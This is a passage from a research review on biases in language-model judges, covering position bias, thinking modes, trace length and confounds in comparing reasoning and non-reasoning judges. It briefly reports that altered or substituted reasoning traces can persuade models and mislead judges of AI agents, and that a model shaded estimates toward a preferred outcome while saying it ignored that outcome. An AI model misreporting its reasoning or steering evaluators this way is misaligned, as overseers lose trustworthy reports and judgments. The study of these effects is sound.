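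The trace's content still mattered somewhat. Substituting a different model's trace on the same question lowered the success rate to 32.4%, below the rate for the argument alone. A trace that doesn't match the argument apparently gives the other model a reason to doubt the argument.

Altered reasoning can also mislead judges that evaluate AI agents, and giving those judges more computation reduces the problem only in part.

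### Chains with steps missing

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested whether judges notice when reasoning is incomplete. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct, and deleted 10% to 70% of the steps in the middle of each. Three judges, including the reasoning model o4-mini, then scored each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores, for which it was given the full solution and a list of the deleted steps.

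| Middle steps removed | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

All three judges gave too much credit at every level. Mittal and Arike argue that judges treat surface coherence as evidence that nothing is missing. The size of the error is uncertain, though, because the reference had information about what was cut and the judges did not. GPT-4.1 gave heavily cut solutions 2.95 as a judge and 2.17 as the reference, and this information was the main difference between the two roles. A person who saw only the shortened solution might also think it reasonably complete, but there are no human scores to check this.

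The reasoning model, o4-mini, overrated the solutions least at every level, though its lead over GPT-4.1 was small. It also did best at separating sound steps from unsound ones in another test, where the researchers replaced one step with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the steps before it. Shown the solution up to that point, o4-mini flagged 92.0% of the bad steps and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the good ones. GPT-4.1's rates were 82.7% and 11.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught slightly more bad steps than o4-mini, 94.7%, but also flagged 29.6% of the good ones.

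When o4-mini accepted a bad step, its explanation tended to include the claim that the step "directly follows", without the checking that appeared when it caught an error. It was more likely to miss errors in ordinary prose than errors in steps full of mathematical symbols. So a reasoning judge can still accept a step because it sounds right, even if it does so less often than the other two.

### Whether judges that reason defer more

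The evidence that judges defer to reasoning-like text is fairly strong. It comes from several research groups, and the effect in Tu and colleagues' experiment is far too large to be noise. But most of the evidence concerns judges that give a direct verdict. Tu and colleagues didn't ask their judges to reason first, which they list as a limitation, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes a judge more or less likely to defer to such text.

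The claim that reasoning judges defer more has much less support. It rests mainly on the lower consistency of reasoning models in THEATER, which noise could explain, and the most closely controlled comparison suggests the opposite. Zhao and colleagues used models with a thinking mode, including Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and switched it on and off in the model under pressure to change its answer. On factual questions the model had first answered correctly, thinking lowered the rate at which it adopted the wrong answer by 3.4 points on average. When the message included the opposing model's trace, thinking lowered the rate by 10.4 points. If the model had treated the other model's reasoning as its own, thinking should have made it easier to persuade in that condition.

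The benefit may not extend to every model or to questions without a checkable answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) measured how easily arguments sway models that decide legal questions. Large closed models were harder to persuade at a higher reasoning setting in five of six comparisons. Among smaller closed models and several open ones, the versions that reasoned more were easier to persuade. These open models included Qwen3-32B, which was also among the models that thinking protected on factual questions. Running Tu and colleagues' experiment on both kinds of question, with each judge's thinking switched on and off, would directly test whether the benefit depends on the model and the kind of question.

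## Whether the gain comes from reasoning or from capability and training data

When a reasoning judge is less biased than another judge, its reasoning trace is only one possible cause. Reasoning models are trained on different data from the models researchers compare them with, and are often newer and more capable. Researchers may also run the two judges at different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words and so how often its verdict changes by chance.

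Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and concluded that reasoning models and frontier models have less position bias than small, cheap ones. But they suppressed built-in reasoning in every judge that has it, so that reasoning can't explain the difference. The cause is most likely the models' size or training.

### Four ways to compare judges

The table ranks the available comparisons by how much they hold fixed, with the strictest at the top.

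| Comparison | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One model with reasoning on and off | Weights, size, release date | How the developers trained each mode, sampling settings |
| Judges fine-tuned on the same labels | Starting model, labelled pairs | Training method, final weights |
| Sibling models | Base model or model family | All later training and its data |
| Unrelated models | The test | Almost everything else |

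The choice of comparison can change the size of the apparent effect. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two of these designs with judges of about the same size. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9%. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a related model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs raised accuracy from 67.3% to 79.9%, more than twice the gain. Some of that extra gain may come from DeepSeek's training data. But Llama also made more errors to begin with. Errors fell by 32% in the Qwen comparison and 39% in the Llama comparison, so the two gains are closer by that measure.

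Fine-tuning a reasoning judge and a non-reasoning judge on the same labels rules out better labels as the reason one scores higher. *Reward Reasoning Model* makes this comparison, using a non-reasoning control called DirectJudge. At 7B, the reasoning judge scored 90.0% on mathematics and programming against DirectJudge's 79.5%, but 80.7% on safety against DirectJudge's 85.5%. However, both judges started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, so DirectJudge had to learn not to reason. A direct judge built from a model without that training might have done better.

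Many of the results on whether reasoning judges keep the old biases come from comparing related models, such as R1 and DeepSeek-V3, where the reasoning model also had extra training. That training could explain the results just as well as the reasoning written before the score.

### What the thinking switch leaves different

Turning reasoning on and off in the same model still compares two modes that the developers trained differently. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained a thinking model, then fine-tuned it on both thinking and non-thinking examples. The model generated the thinking examples itself, and the developers kept the good ones. They compiled the non-thinking examples separately and checked their quality with automatically generated checklists.

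Only the flagship Qwen3 models went through this process. The models from 0.6B to 14B learned both modes from the flagships, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. Every Qwen3 judge that Jayarao and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues tested was one of these smaller models. To turn thinking off, the software starts the model's reply with an empty thinking block, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer.

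If the developers trained the non-thinking mode less well, comparing the two modes will exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. Qwen seems to have thought that combining the modes reduced quality. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2 and offers low compute version* quotes Qwen's announcement that it would train the two kinds of model separately to "get the best quality possible". Qwen's documentation lists the next release, Qwen3-2507, as separate Instruct-only and Thinking-only models.

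Comparing a model's scores with thinking on and off can also understate the benefit of reasoning, because the model may still reason when thinking is off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen3 models mathematics and science questions with thinking off, and had another model classify the replies. Between 92% and 100% of the replies contained reasoning in the visible answer, even though the thinking block was empty. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also describes the non-thinking mode of released models as a softened form of thinking.

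To measure this effect, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of a 7B Qwen2.5 model, one on examples with thinking, one on examples without it, and a hybrid on both. The table gives each version's accuracy on MATH500.

| Version | Thinking on | Thinking off | Average length with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only with thinking | 86.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Trained only without thinking | n/a | 53.1% | 430 tokens |
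| Hybrid | 86.1% | 77.4% | 2,971 tokens |

Turning on thinking raises the hybrid model's score by 8.7 points, while the specialised thinking and non-thinking models differ by 33.6 points. With thinking off, the hybrid's answers were about seven times as long as the specialised non-thinking model's and full of words such as "wait", so the hybrid was often still reasoning. This varies with the questions. On AIME24, a harder competition test, the hybrid's non-thinking answers were short and scored only 5%.

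The problem also depends on whether the prompt lets the judge reason before giving its verdict. Zhang and colleagues asked the non-thinking judge for "a short explanation", so they compared a short explanation with a long reasoning trace.

Sampling settings are easier to control. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 with and without thinking. Jayarao and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without it. The lower temperature makes the thinking judge's word choice less random, but Jayarao and colleagues also let it choose from a wider range of words, so the net effect on its consistency is unclear.

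Thinking modes also differ between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with thinking on and off. The average reasoning trace ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. A difference in the effect of thinking between two models may therefore only reflect how much each one wrote.

### How accuracy alone raises consistency

A further problem affects even a perfect switch. If reasoning makes a judge more accurate, its verdicts will usually become more consistent whether or not its position bias changes. Suppose a judge has no position bias and is right with probability *p* each time it sees a pair, independently in the two orders. Its choice stays the same if it is right both times or wrong both times:

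consistency = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

When *p* rises from 0.77 to 0.96, consistency rises from 0.65 to 0.92, so a position test would show a 27-point gain even in a judge with no position bias.

Real judges are usually more consistent than this because some pairs are easy and others mislead them in both orders. Position bias pulls the other way. Both can go into the formula:

consistency = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 2*v* − 2*d*²

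Here *v* is the variance, across pairs, of the judge's chance of being right, and *d* is half the difference between its accuracy when the better answer comes first and when it comes second. Because *d* is squared, a moderate position bias has little effect on consistency. A judge that is right 87% of the time in one order and 67% in the other has a *d* of 0.10, which lowers its consistency by only 2 points. Raising its average accuracy from 77% to 79% would offset that.

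Jayarao and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-4B fit this pattern. On Chat, thinking raised accuracy only from 95.11% to 96.09%, and position consistency stayed at 95.25%. On Reasoning, accuracy rose from 77.06% to 96.08% and consistency from 76.44% to 96.40%.

Accuracy and consistency together show how many pairs the judge got right in both orders. Each reversal gives one right verdict and one wrong one, so if *c* is consistency:

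right in both orders = *p* − (1 − *c*)/2

wrong in both orders = (1 − *p*) − (1 − *c*)/2

Applied to Qwen3-4B, the formulas give these shares, first with thinking off and then with it on.

| Subset | Right in both orders | Reversed | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.7% → 93.7% | 4.8% → 4.8% | 2.5% → 1.5% |
| Chat Hard | 46.5% → 68.8% | 27.2% → 20.0% | 26.3% → 11.2% |
| Safety | 78.7% → 84.4% | 11.1% → 6.6% | 10.3% → 9.0% |
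| Reasoning | 65.3% → 94.3% | 23.6% → 3.6% | 11.2% → 2.1% |

Jayarao and colleagues don't report this breakdown. It is approximate because it combines accuracy figures for all of RewardBench with consistency figures from a sample of 1,000 items. If they sampled each subset in proportion to its size, about 480 of those items were Reasoning pairs. The consistency figure for the Reasoning subset without thinking could then be off by about 4 points in either direction, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by about 2. The Chat and Chat Hard figures are based on fewer pairs.

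On Chat Hard, the judge's accuracy rose by about 19 points. About 15 of those points came from pairs where it had previously picked the wrong answer in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain those errors. Thinking may have made the judge rely less on some other cue, such as length, or may have helped it understand the question. On Reasoning, about half of the accuracy gain came from fewer reversals.

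The simple formula can also estimate how much of the rise in consistency the rise in accuracy would produce.

| Subset | Rise predicted from accuracy alone | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.8 points | 0.0 |
| Chat Hard | 14.5 points | 7.2 |
| Safety | 5.0 points | 4.5 |
| Reasoning | 27.8 points | 20.0 |

The predicted rise is at least as large as the actual one in every subset, so a fall in position bias isn't needed to explain these results. But thinking also changed which pairs the judge found hard, so the variance *v* could have fallen enough to hide a real reduction in bias.

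### Where reasoning raises accuracy

Better accuracy could account for much of the gain in consistency, and how much reasoning improves accuracy depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 judges of three sizes on RewardBench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that includes factual errors and detailed instructions. Accuracy improved most, relative to the extra computation, on mathematics and programming questions. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and in some cases accuracy fell.

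The study includes no bias tests, but its comparison of model sizes is useful:

| Qwen3 judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 points | 28% |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 points | 25% |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 points | 32% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models can improve less from thinking because they already judge more accurately without it. They measure the possible improvement by how often a model's judgments with and without thinking disagree, since choosing the better mode can help only in those cases. The average gain doesn't shrink steadily with size, as the 8B judge gained slightly more than the 4B judge. At every size, though, thinking removed between a quarter and a third of the errors. A larger judge therefore seems to gain less mainly because it has fewer errors to correct.

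In one of their examples, thinking led a judge to check the math instead of relying on a surface cue. Two answers tried to count how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, the judge preferred the answer with more detailed explanations, even though it miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. With thinking, the judge counted seven multiples of 7, added one because 49 is 7 × 7, and chose the answer that gave 8.

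In another example, about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge picked the better answer when it didn't reason first. When it did, it criticised that answer for not fully explaining the choice of tuning fork and picked the other one. Zhang and colleagues say reasoning can do harm when it brings in irrelevant considerations. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often either outcome occurs.

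Reasoning on only some comparisons can be more accurate than reasoning on all of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program (a router) to predict from the question and answers whether reasoning was worth its cost. With the Llama siblings, the router reached 80.9% accuracy at 2.9 times the cost of the ordinary judge, while reasoning every time reached 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. Letting the judge itself decide didn't help, because Qwen3 reasoned on more than 99% of comparisons at every model size.

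### Tests where accuracy can't explain the result

When questions have no right answer, a reduction in bias can't come from more accurate answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, turning on thinking made judgments more consistent across demographic groups in three of the five models and less consistent in none. Because each model had the same weights in both modes, this is fairly good evidence that reasoning can reduce the influence of an irrelevant factor without correcting factual mistakes. Overall agreement between the models barely changed, from 0.78 without thinking to 0.79 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement.

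Position bias went the other way in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which estimates models' attitudes to risk from choices with no right answer. Four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters chose with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. A statistical model then estimated how strongly position affected each model's choices, with zero meaning no effect:

| Model | Without a chain of thought | With a chain of thought |
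|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

The position effect grew in all four models and changed direction in Qwen3-8B. Some of this growth may come from the models becoming more decisive overall, since their estimated decisiveness usually rose too. In Qwen3-8B, estimated decisiveness roughly doubled, while the size of the position effect nearly quadrupled. These were small models prompted to reason, whereas the study of moral judgments used frontier models with built-in thinking, so both results may be right.

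An accurate judge can also have a strong position bias. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a machine-learning experiment and a version of it with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position biases, but in the order where it chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0% of the time, so it wasn't just guessing. The researchers suggest that reading the flawed version may distort how a model judges the sound one. Even when a model chose correctly, the order often affected the length of its trace and its stated confidence.

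*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* similarly found that the most accurate way for judges to rate a whole list of responses was to rate it directly, but this method also had the most position bias. A method with an intermediate step had the least position bias.

Thinking also doesn't always help when there is something to check. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much a source influenced four models, three from the Claude 4.5 family and Qwen3-32B, with thinking on and off. The models largely ignored sources whose research methods made no sense. But in both modes, sources with impossible statistics influenced them almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, so the models evidently didn't check the numbers even with thinking on, when they could have.

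Zhou and colleagues' training experiment gives better evidence that learning to reason does more than raise accuracy. Their bias sensitivity rate starts from right verdicts, but some of those were lucky guesses. Suppose a judge with accuracy *p* knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. It will guess wrong on a share 1 − *p* of all pairs and guess right equally often. Half of the lucky guesses would go wrong on a second attempt, so even without any bias:

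right verdicts that become wrong = (1 − *p*) ÷ 2*p*

For Qwen2.5-7B, with 71.8% accuracy, this gives about 20%. After the judge learned to reason about ordinary pairs, its accuracy rose to 73.1%, which gives about 18%. The measured rate fell by about 6 points, but the gain in accuracy would explain only about 1. The other 5 could come from reasoning, practice at grading, or less random verdicts.

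### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would train two judges from the same base model on the same labelled pairs, one to give only a verdict and the other to reason first. Researchers would test each judge with a reasoning trace allowed and with it suppressed, using the same sampling settings throughout. When suppressing the trace, they would let the judge write only a single letter, so that it couldn't reason in a visible explanation. They should also repeat the test on released models whose thinking can be turned on and off, because a result from newly trained judges might not apply to those models.

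The test would need pairs on which a more accurate judge has no advantage. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) is a useful example because it tests judges on pairs of identical answers as well as pairs with a real difference. If a judge keeps preferring one of two identical answers, only their position can explain the preference. Identical answers are unusual in practice, however, so the experiment should also include pairs that all the judges nearly always get right. The researchers would need to pick these pairs using one set of runs and measure bias on another. Otherwise, they would include some pairs that a judge had got right by luck and mistake its later errors for bias.

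The researchers should also rerun every unchanged prompt several times and record which position each judge favoured. In *BayesJudge*, for example, 38 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 142 order-driven verdicts favoured the first answer, 68 favoured the second and 36 fitted neither pattern.

The possible causes predict different results:

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Bias falls only when the judge writes a trace, even on pairs of equal difficulty for all judges | The reasoning trace |
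| The judge trained to reason stays less biased with its trace suppressed | Training |
| The difference disappears on identical answers and on pairs that all judges get right | Better accuracy |
| The difference disappears after subtracting changes on unchanged prompts | Less random verdicts |

Such a test would need about 1,050 pairs in each condition for each kind of question to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in consistency from 92% to 95%, or somewhat fewer if all the judges saw the same pairs. Jayarao and colleagues used 1,000 items divided among four subsets, which were enough to detect the large change on the Reasoning subset but too few to measure small changes on Chat.

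## Whether longer thinking reduces bias or increases it

Developers can try to make a judge less biased by turning on its thinking mode or by letting it think for longer, and the two changes may have different effects. A few hundred words of thinking might be enough for a judge to identify an opinion poll as irrelevant, while a few thousand more might add nothing or lead it to the wrong verdict. The effect of longer thinking matters most to developers who pay for long traces, including those who use a judge's scores to train another model.

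Most of the experiments on both changes had models answer questions or make choices, so applying their results to judges is an inference. It seems reasonable for position bias, since picking the better of two answers resembles picking one of four options. But judges also read long answers written by other models, which most of these experiments don't involve. Chen, Wei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in judges and found that harmful self-preference fell with each increase, though the longest reasoning traces came from models with extra training.

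### Turning thinking on

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used the four-option exam questions in MMLU. They put the right answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured

position gap = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

Eight models answered directly and then with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt. Built-in thinking was off both times.

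| Model | Gap, direct answer | Gap, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The average gap fell from 8.0 points to 3.5, though there were exceptions. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, GPT-5.2's gap rose from 2.2 points without reasoning to 8.1 with it.

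Li and colleagues tested built-in thinking only on the two DeepSeek models. In one test, they gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the list. Accuracy varied less across positions with thinking on, and they describe thinking models as almost immune to position bias. However, the models showed little position bias even with thinking off. The gap between the highest and lowest of their five accuracy figures ranged from 2.1 to 6.3 points across four languages, and some of that gap would appear by chance, since random variation alone would make the figures differ.

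Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile contradictory documents in 38% of them and had missed the most relevant document in another 28%. The rest had no clear explanation. Much of the benefit therefore came from reading the documents better, which makes the model more accurate and, as a result, more consistent across positions.

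By contrast, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that a chain-of-thought prompt increased the effect of position in all four small models when they chose between investments, where no option is correct. In the study's other tests, moving an option affected the strength of a model's preference more than which option it preferred. This suggests that the order of the options changes the final choice only when the model is close to indifferent.

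### How thinking sharpens a lean

One mechanism could account for both results. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* that thinking makes a model more confident in whichever decision its trace is already leading to. On this account, thinking reinforces a fair decision when the evidence in the trace is sound and strengthens the bias when that evidence is biased.

One study tested three open 32-billion-parameter models, each with thinking on and off. The models read short descriptions of people and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. Every description had two versions that differed only in the person's sex or race. A pair counts as a flip if the model's predictions for the two versions differ.

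With thinking, the share of the 41,404 pairs with different decisions rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. Thinking removed 620 of these flips and created 3,508. The share rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

To see how the flips developed, Pan and colleagues cut each trace into ten equal parts. They gave the model the first part and made it answer immediately, then did the same with the first two parts, and so on. In pairs that flipped only with thinking, the model usually kept its original decision on one version and drifted toward the opposite decision on the other. In these pairs, the probability of "yes" differed between the two versions by an average of 2.4 percentage points without thinking and 83.5 at the end of the trace. Where thinking removed a flip, the average difference shrank from 14.3 points to 2.2.

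The researchers grouped pairs by how they ended, so a large final difference among the new flips partly results from the grouping. Thinking also had far more opportunities to create flips than to remove them, because the models had agreed on 40,716 pairs beforehand and disagreed on only 688. It removed 90% of those disagreements.

Many of the new flips may not reflect a stable prejudice either. With thinking on, the models flipped on 9.9% of the pairs that had flipped before and 8.6% of the pairs that hadn't, so an earlier flip hardly predicted a later one. Random sampling can't be the cause, because the models always chose their most likely next word. But changing "he" to "she" can still change the course of a long reasoning trace, just as changing a neutral word might. Comparing these flips with those caused by neutral changes would show how many are due to sex or race.

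The new flips also split fairly evenly overall, with 1,638 in one direction and 1,870 in the other, but in some settings they leaned clearly one way. When QwQ-32B predicted reoffending, 269 of its 351 new flips were cases where it predicted that the non-white version of the defendant would reoffend and the white version would not.

A simple formula illustrates how sharpening could reduce position bias on some comparisons and increase it on others. Let *c* be how strongly the content favours a given answer, *b* the pull of the first position, and *g* how much thinking sharpens the judge's preference:

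log-odds of picking the answer = *g* × (*c* + *b*) when it comes first, and *g* × (*c* − *b*) when it comes second

(Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of picking the answer divided by the chance of not picking it.) Suppose *b* is 0.1 and thinking raises *g* from 1 to 10:

| Comparison | Chance of picking the answer when first and when second, without sharpening | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|
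| The answer is better (*c* = 0.5) | 65% and 60% | 99.8% and 98.2% |
| The answers are equally good (*c* = 0) | 52% and 48% | 73% and 27% |

In an example with invented numbers, longer thinking reduces the effect of position from about 5 points to less than 2 when one answer is better, but increases it from 5 points to 46 when the answers are equally good. This pattern agrees with the results on exam questions, which have right answers, and on investments, which don't. If judges behave the same way, longer thinking should make them less affected by order when one answer is clearly better and more affected when the two are close.

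Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying a preference strengthens it but never reverses it, and the position effect reversed in Qwen3-8B, one of the four economic models. Thinking can also increase *c* itself by helping the model find a mistake it would otherwise have missed.

### Whether longer traces contain more bias

*More Thinking, More Bias* (May 2026) makes the most direct case that longer thinking increases bias. In 12 of the 13 configurations it tested, longer reasoning traces were associated with more position bias after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.11 and 0.41.

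A partial correlation measures how closely two things vary together once a third has been taken into account. With *L* for trace length, *B* for position bias and *A* for accuracy, it is

partial correlation = (*r*<sub>LB</sub> − *r*<sub>LA</sub>*r*<sub>BA</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>LA</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>BA</sub>²))

where each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of them. Squaring the reported values shows that length accounts for between 1% and 17% of the variation in position bias that accuracy leaves unexplained. The effect is modest, but its direction is unusually consistent.

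Question difficulty could produce the same pattern. Models write more about hard questions, and position has more influence when a model is unsure. Controlling for accuracy removes only part of this problem, because two questions that a model answers correctly can still differ greatly in how hard they are for it.

For example, suppose difficulty correlates at 0.6 with trace length, 0.5 with position bias and −0.5 with accuracy, and nothing else connects the three. Trace length and position bias then correlate at 0.30. Controlling for accuracy lowers this only to 0.24, near the middle of the reported range, even though length has no effect on bias in this example.

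Difficulty has misled researchers who study traces for other purposes. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) examined claims that the beginning of a trace predicts whether the model will solve a mathematics problem. On 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that did not use the trace predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

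Bulut then reconstructed a published method that predicts success from signals early in the trace. It scored 0.849 on attempts pooled across different problems. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, the method did no better than chance at any of ten points in the trace, scoring 0.496 at one of them. The signals had mostly distinguished easy problems from hard ones. Researchers could apply the same control to position bias by having a model attempt each question many times and checking whether its longer attempts at that question are more biased.

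### What cutting a trace short can show

*More Thinking, More Bias* also presents a truncation test, the method Pan and colleagues used, as causal evidence. When researchers cut the same trace at several points and compare the answers, the question stays the same, so its difficulty can't explain a change in the answer. This makes truncation better evidence than a correlation across questions.

But cutting a reasoning trace later changes the content the model sees as well as the length. A model might move toward the first option because it has just written a bad argument for it, and another 500 words of sound checking might have moved it the other way. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) fed partial traces back to models and found that their answers improved mainly because of relevant content, not the length of the text.

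The same study found that strong models often recovered from a weaker model's mistaken partial trace if they could continue reasoning, but often repeated the mistake if they had to answer immediately. A truncation test that requires an immediate answer may therefore record a leaning that the model would have corrected a few lines later.

As a further control, Bulut had models start again from scratch with the same total number of tokens, as well as continue from a partial trace. Among 178 combinations of a mathematics problem and a small model, there was only one where the partial trace provided something a fresh start couldn't. A similar control for position bias would help show whether the bias comes from the particular reasoning in a trace or just from how much the model has written.

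### Raising the limit on thinking

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by setting the amount of thinking in advance. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) requested thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The experiment used seven models from four families and paired reasoning models with related non-reasoning models, or with the same model with thinking turned off.

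The test consisted of 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases known from human psychology. They included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward itself, and framing, in which describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice. (Position bias was not one of the six.) Each decision had one version with the biasing feature and one without it, and the model answered by choosing an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale. The size of the bias was

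bias magnitude = |average option with the feature − average option without it| ÷ (number of options − 1)

Averaged over all four families, the reasoning models' bias was larger by 0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074), which is about a third of one step on the 11-point scale. The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning increased bias. If reasoning reduced bias, it probably did so only slightly. The comparison models that Kraishan lists for DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen had average bias magnitudes between 0.24 and 0.29, so even the favourable end of the interval would be a reduction of only about 4%.

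The experiment provides less evidence about longer thinking, because the limits barely changed how much the models wrote. The table shows how many thinking tokens they used on average.

| Limit requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,074 | 1,188 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,321 | 1,555 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,440 | 1,605 |
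| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,436 | 1,617 |

R1 and Qwen3 had no way to turn thinking off and often exceeded the lowest token limit. Claude stayed within its limits, but raising the limit eightfold produced only 42% more thinking. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found no model whose bias reliably fell as it used more. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly with token count, but it used almost the same number of tokens at every limit above zero, so this result compares thinking with no thinking.

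Another problem is that the overall score ignores direction, so random variation between answers counts as bias, and Kraishan collected only ten answers for each version at each setting. Loss aversion and framing had by far the largest average effects, and on both, the models moved in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan notes that a model that maximised its expected winnings would also show the shift on the loss-aversion questions, so part of what the score counts as bias may be sensible.

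Anchoring moved answers toward an irrelevant number by 0.163 on average, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale, and more thinking didn't reduce this shift. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered it on all five questions, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be due to chance.

Kraishan's null result doesn't contradict *More Thinking, More Bias*, because the two studied different biases and Kraishan's models varied little in how long they thought. Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. Techzine's *Thinking too long makes AI models dumber* describes Anthropic research in which leading models from several companies did worse on some tasks when they reasoned for longer. Claude was sensitive to irrelevant information, which resembles distraction bias, but lower accuracy on such tasks doesn't measure bias in judges.

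### When the first answer determines the length

Trace length is also misleading when a model's first answer affects how long it keeps thinking. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found this when models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt described a bet in which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad one if it was below. Other versions reversed the outcomes. The bet doesn't affect how many spots giraffes have, but most models' estimates leaned toward the good outcome.

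In one example, a bet would send money to a good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The summary of its reasoning lists estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and then 36 million. It stopped there and answered 36 million, after repeatedly saying that it was ignoring the bet.

Models thought longer when their first estimate would have led to the bad outcome. Yet in most models, longer reasoning traces were associated with less bias. A simple example shows how both findings can be true.

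Suppose a model's first estimate is equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold. If it falls on the good side, the model stops. Otherwise the model makes a second estimate, with the same even odds, and gives that as its answer. The short traces all end on the good side, so they look completely biased, while the long traces split evenly, so they look unbiased. But the extra thinking causes all of the bias, because half of all answers would fall on the good side without the second estimates, and three-quarters do with them.

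A judge could stop selectively in the same way. If it tends to favour the first answer, it might stop reasoning as soon as it finds a reason to prefer that answer, but keep checking when the evidence supports the second. Researchers could look for this by comparing the judge's trace lengths on the same pair of answers in both orders, which would keep the pair's difficulty constant.

Other studies suggest that the length of a model's reasoning depends on its initial expectations. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, argue that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it reads a question and reflects excessively when its later reasoning disagrees with that guess. They tested this with two interventions intended to show cause and effect. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, found that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used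 more tokens on material that went against common associations. In both cases, a long trace may mean that the model is working against a bias, so length alone can't show whether the extra thinking reduced bias or increased it.

A short trace is just as hard to interpret. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) points out that a setting that shortens traces may give the model a better answer after the same amount of reasoning, or may only make it stop sooner. Telling which has happened requires comparing answers with and without the setting at the same points in the reasoning.

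### Overthinking as a pattern within the trace

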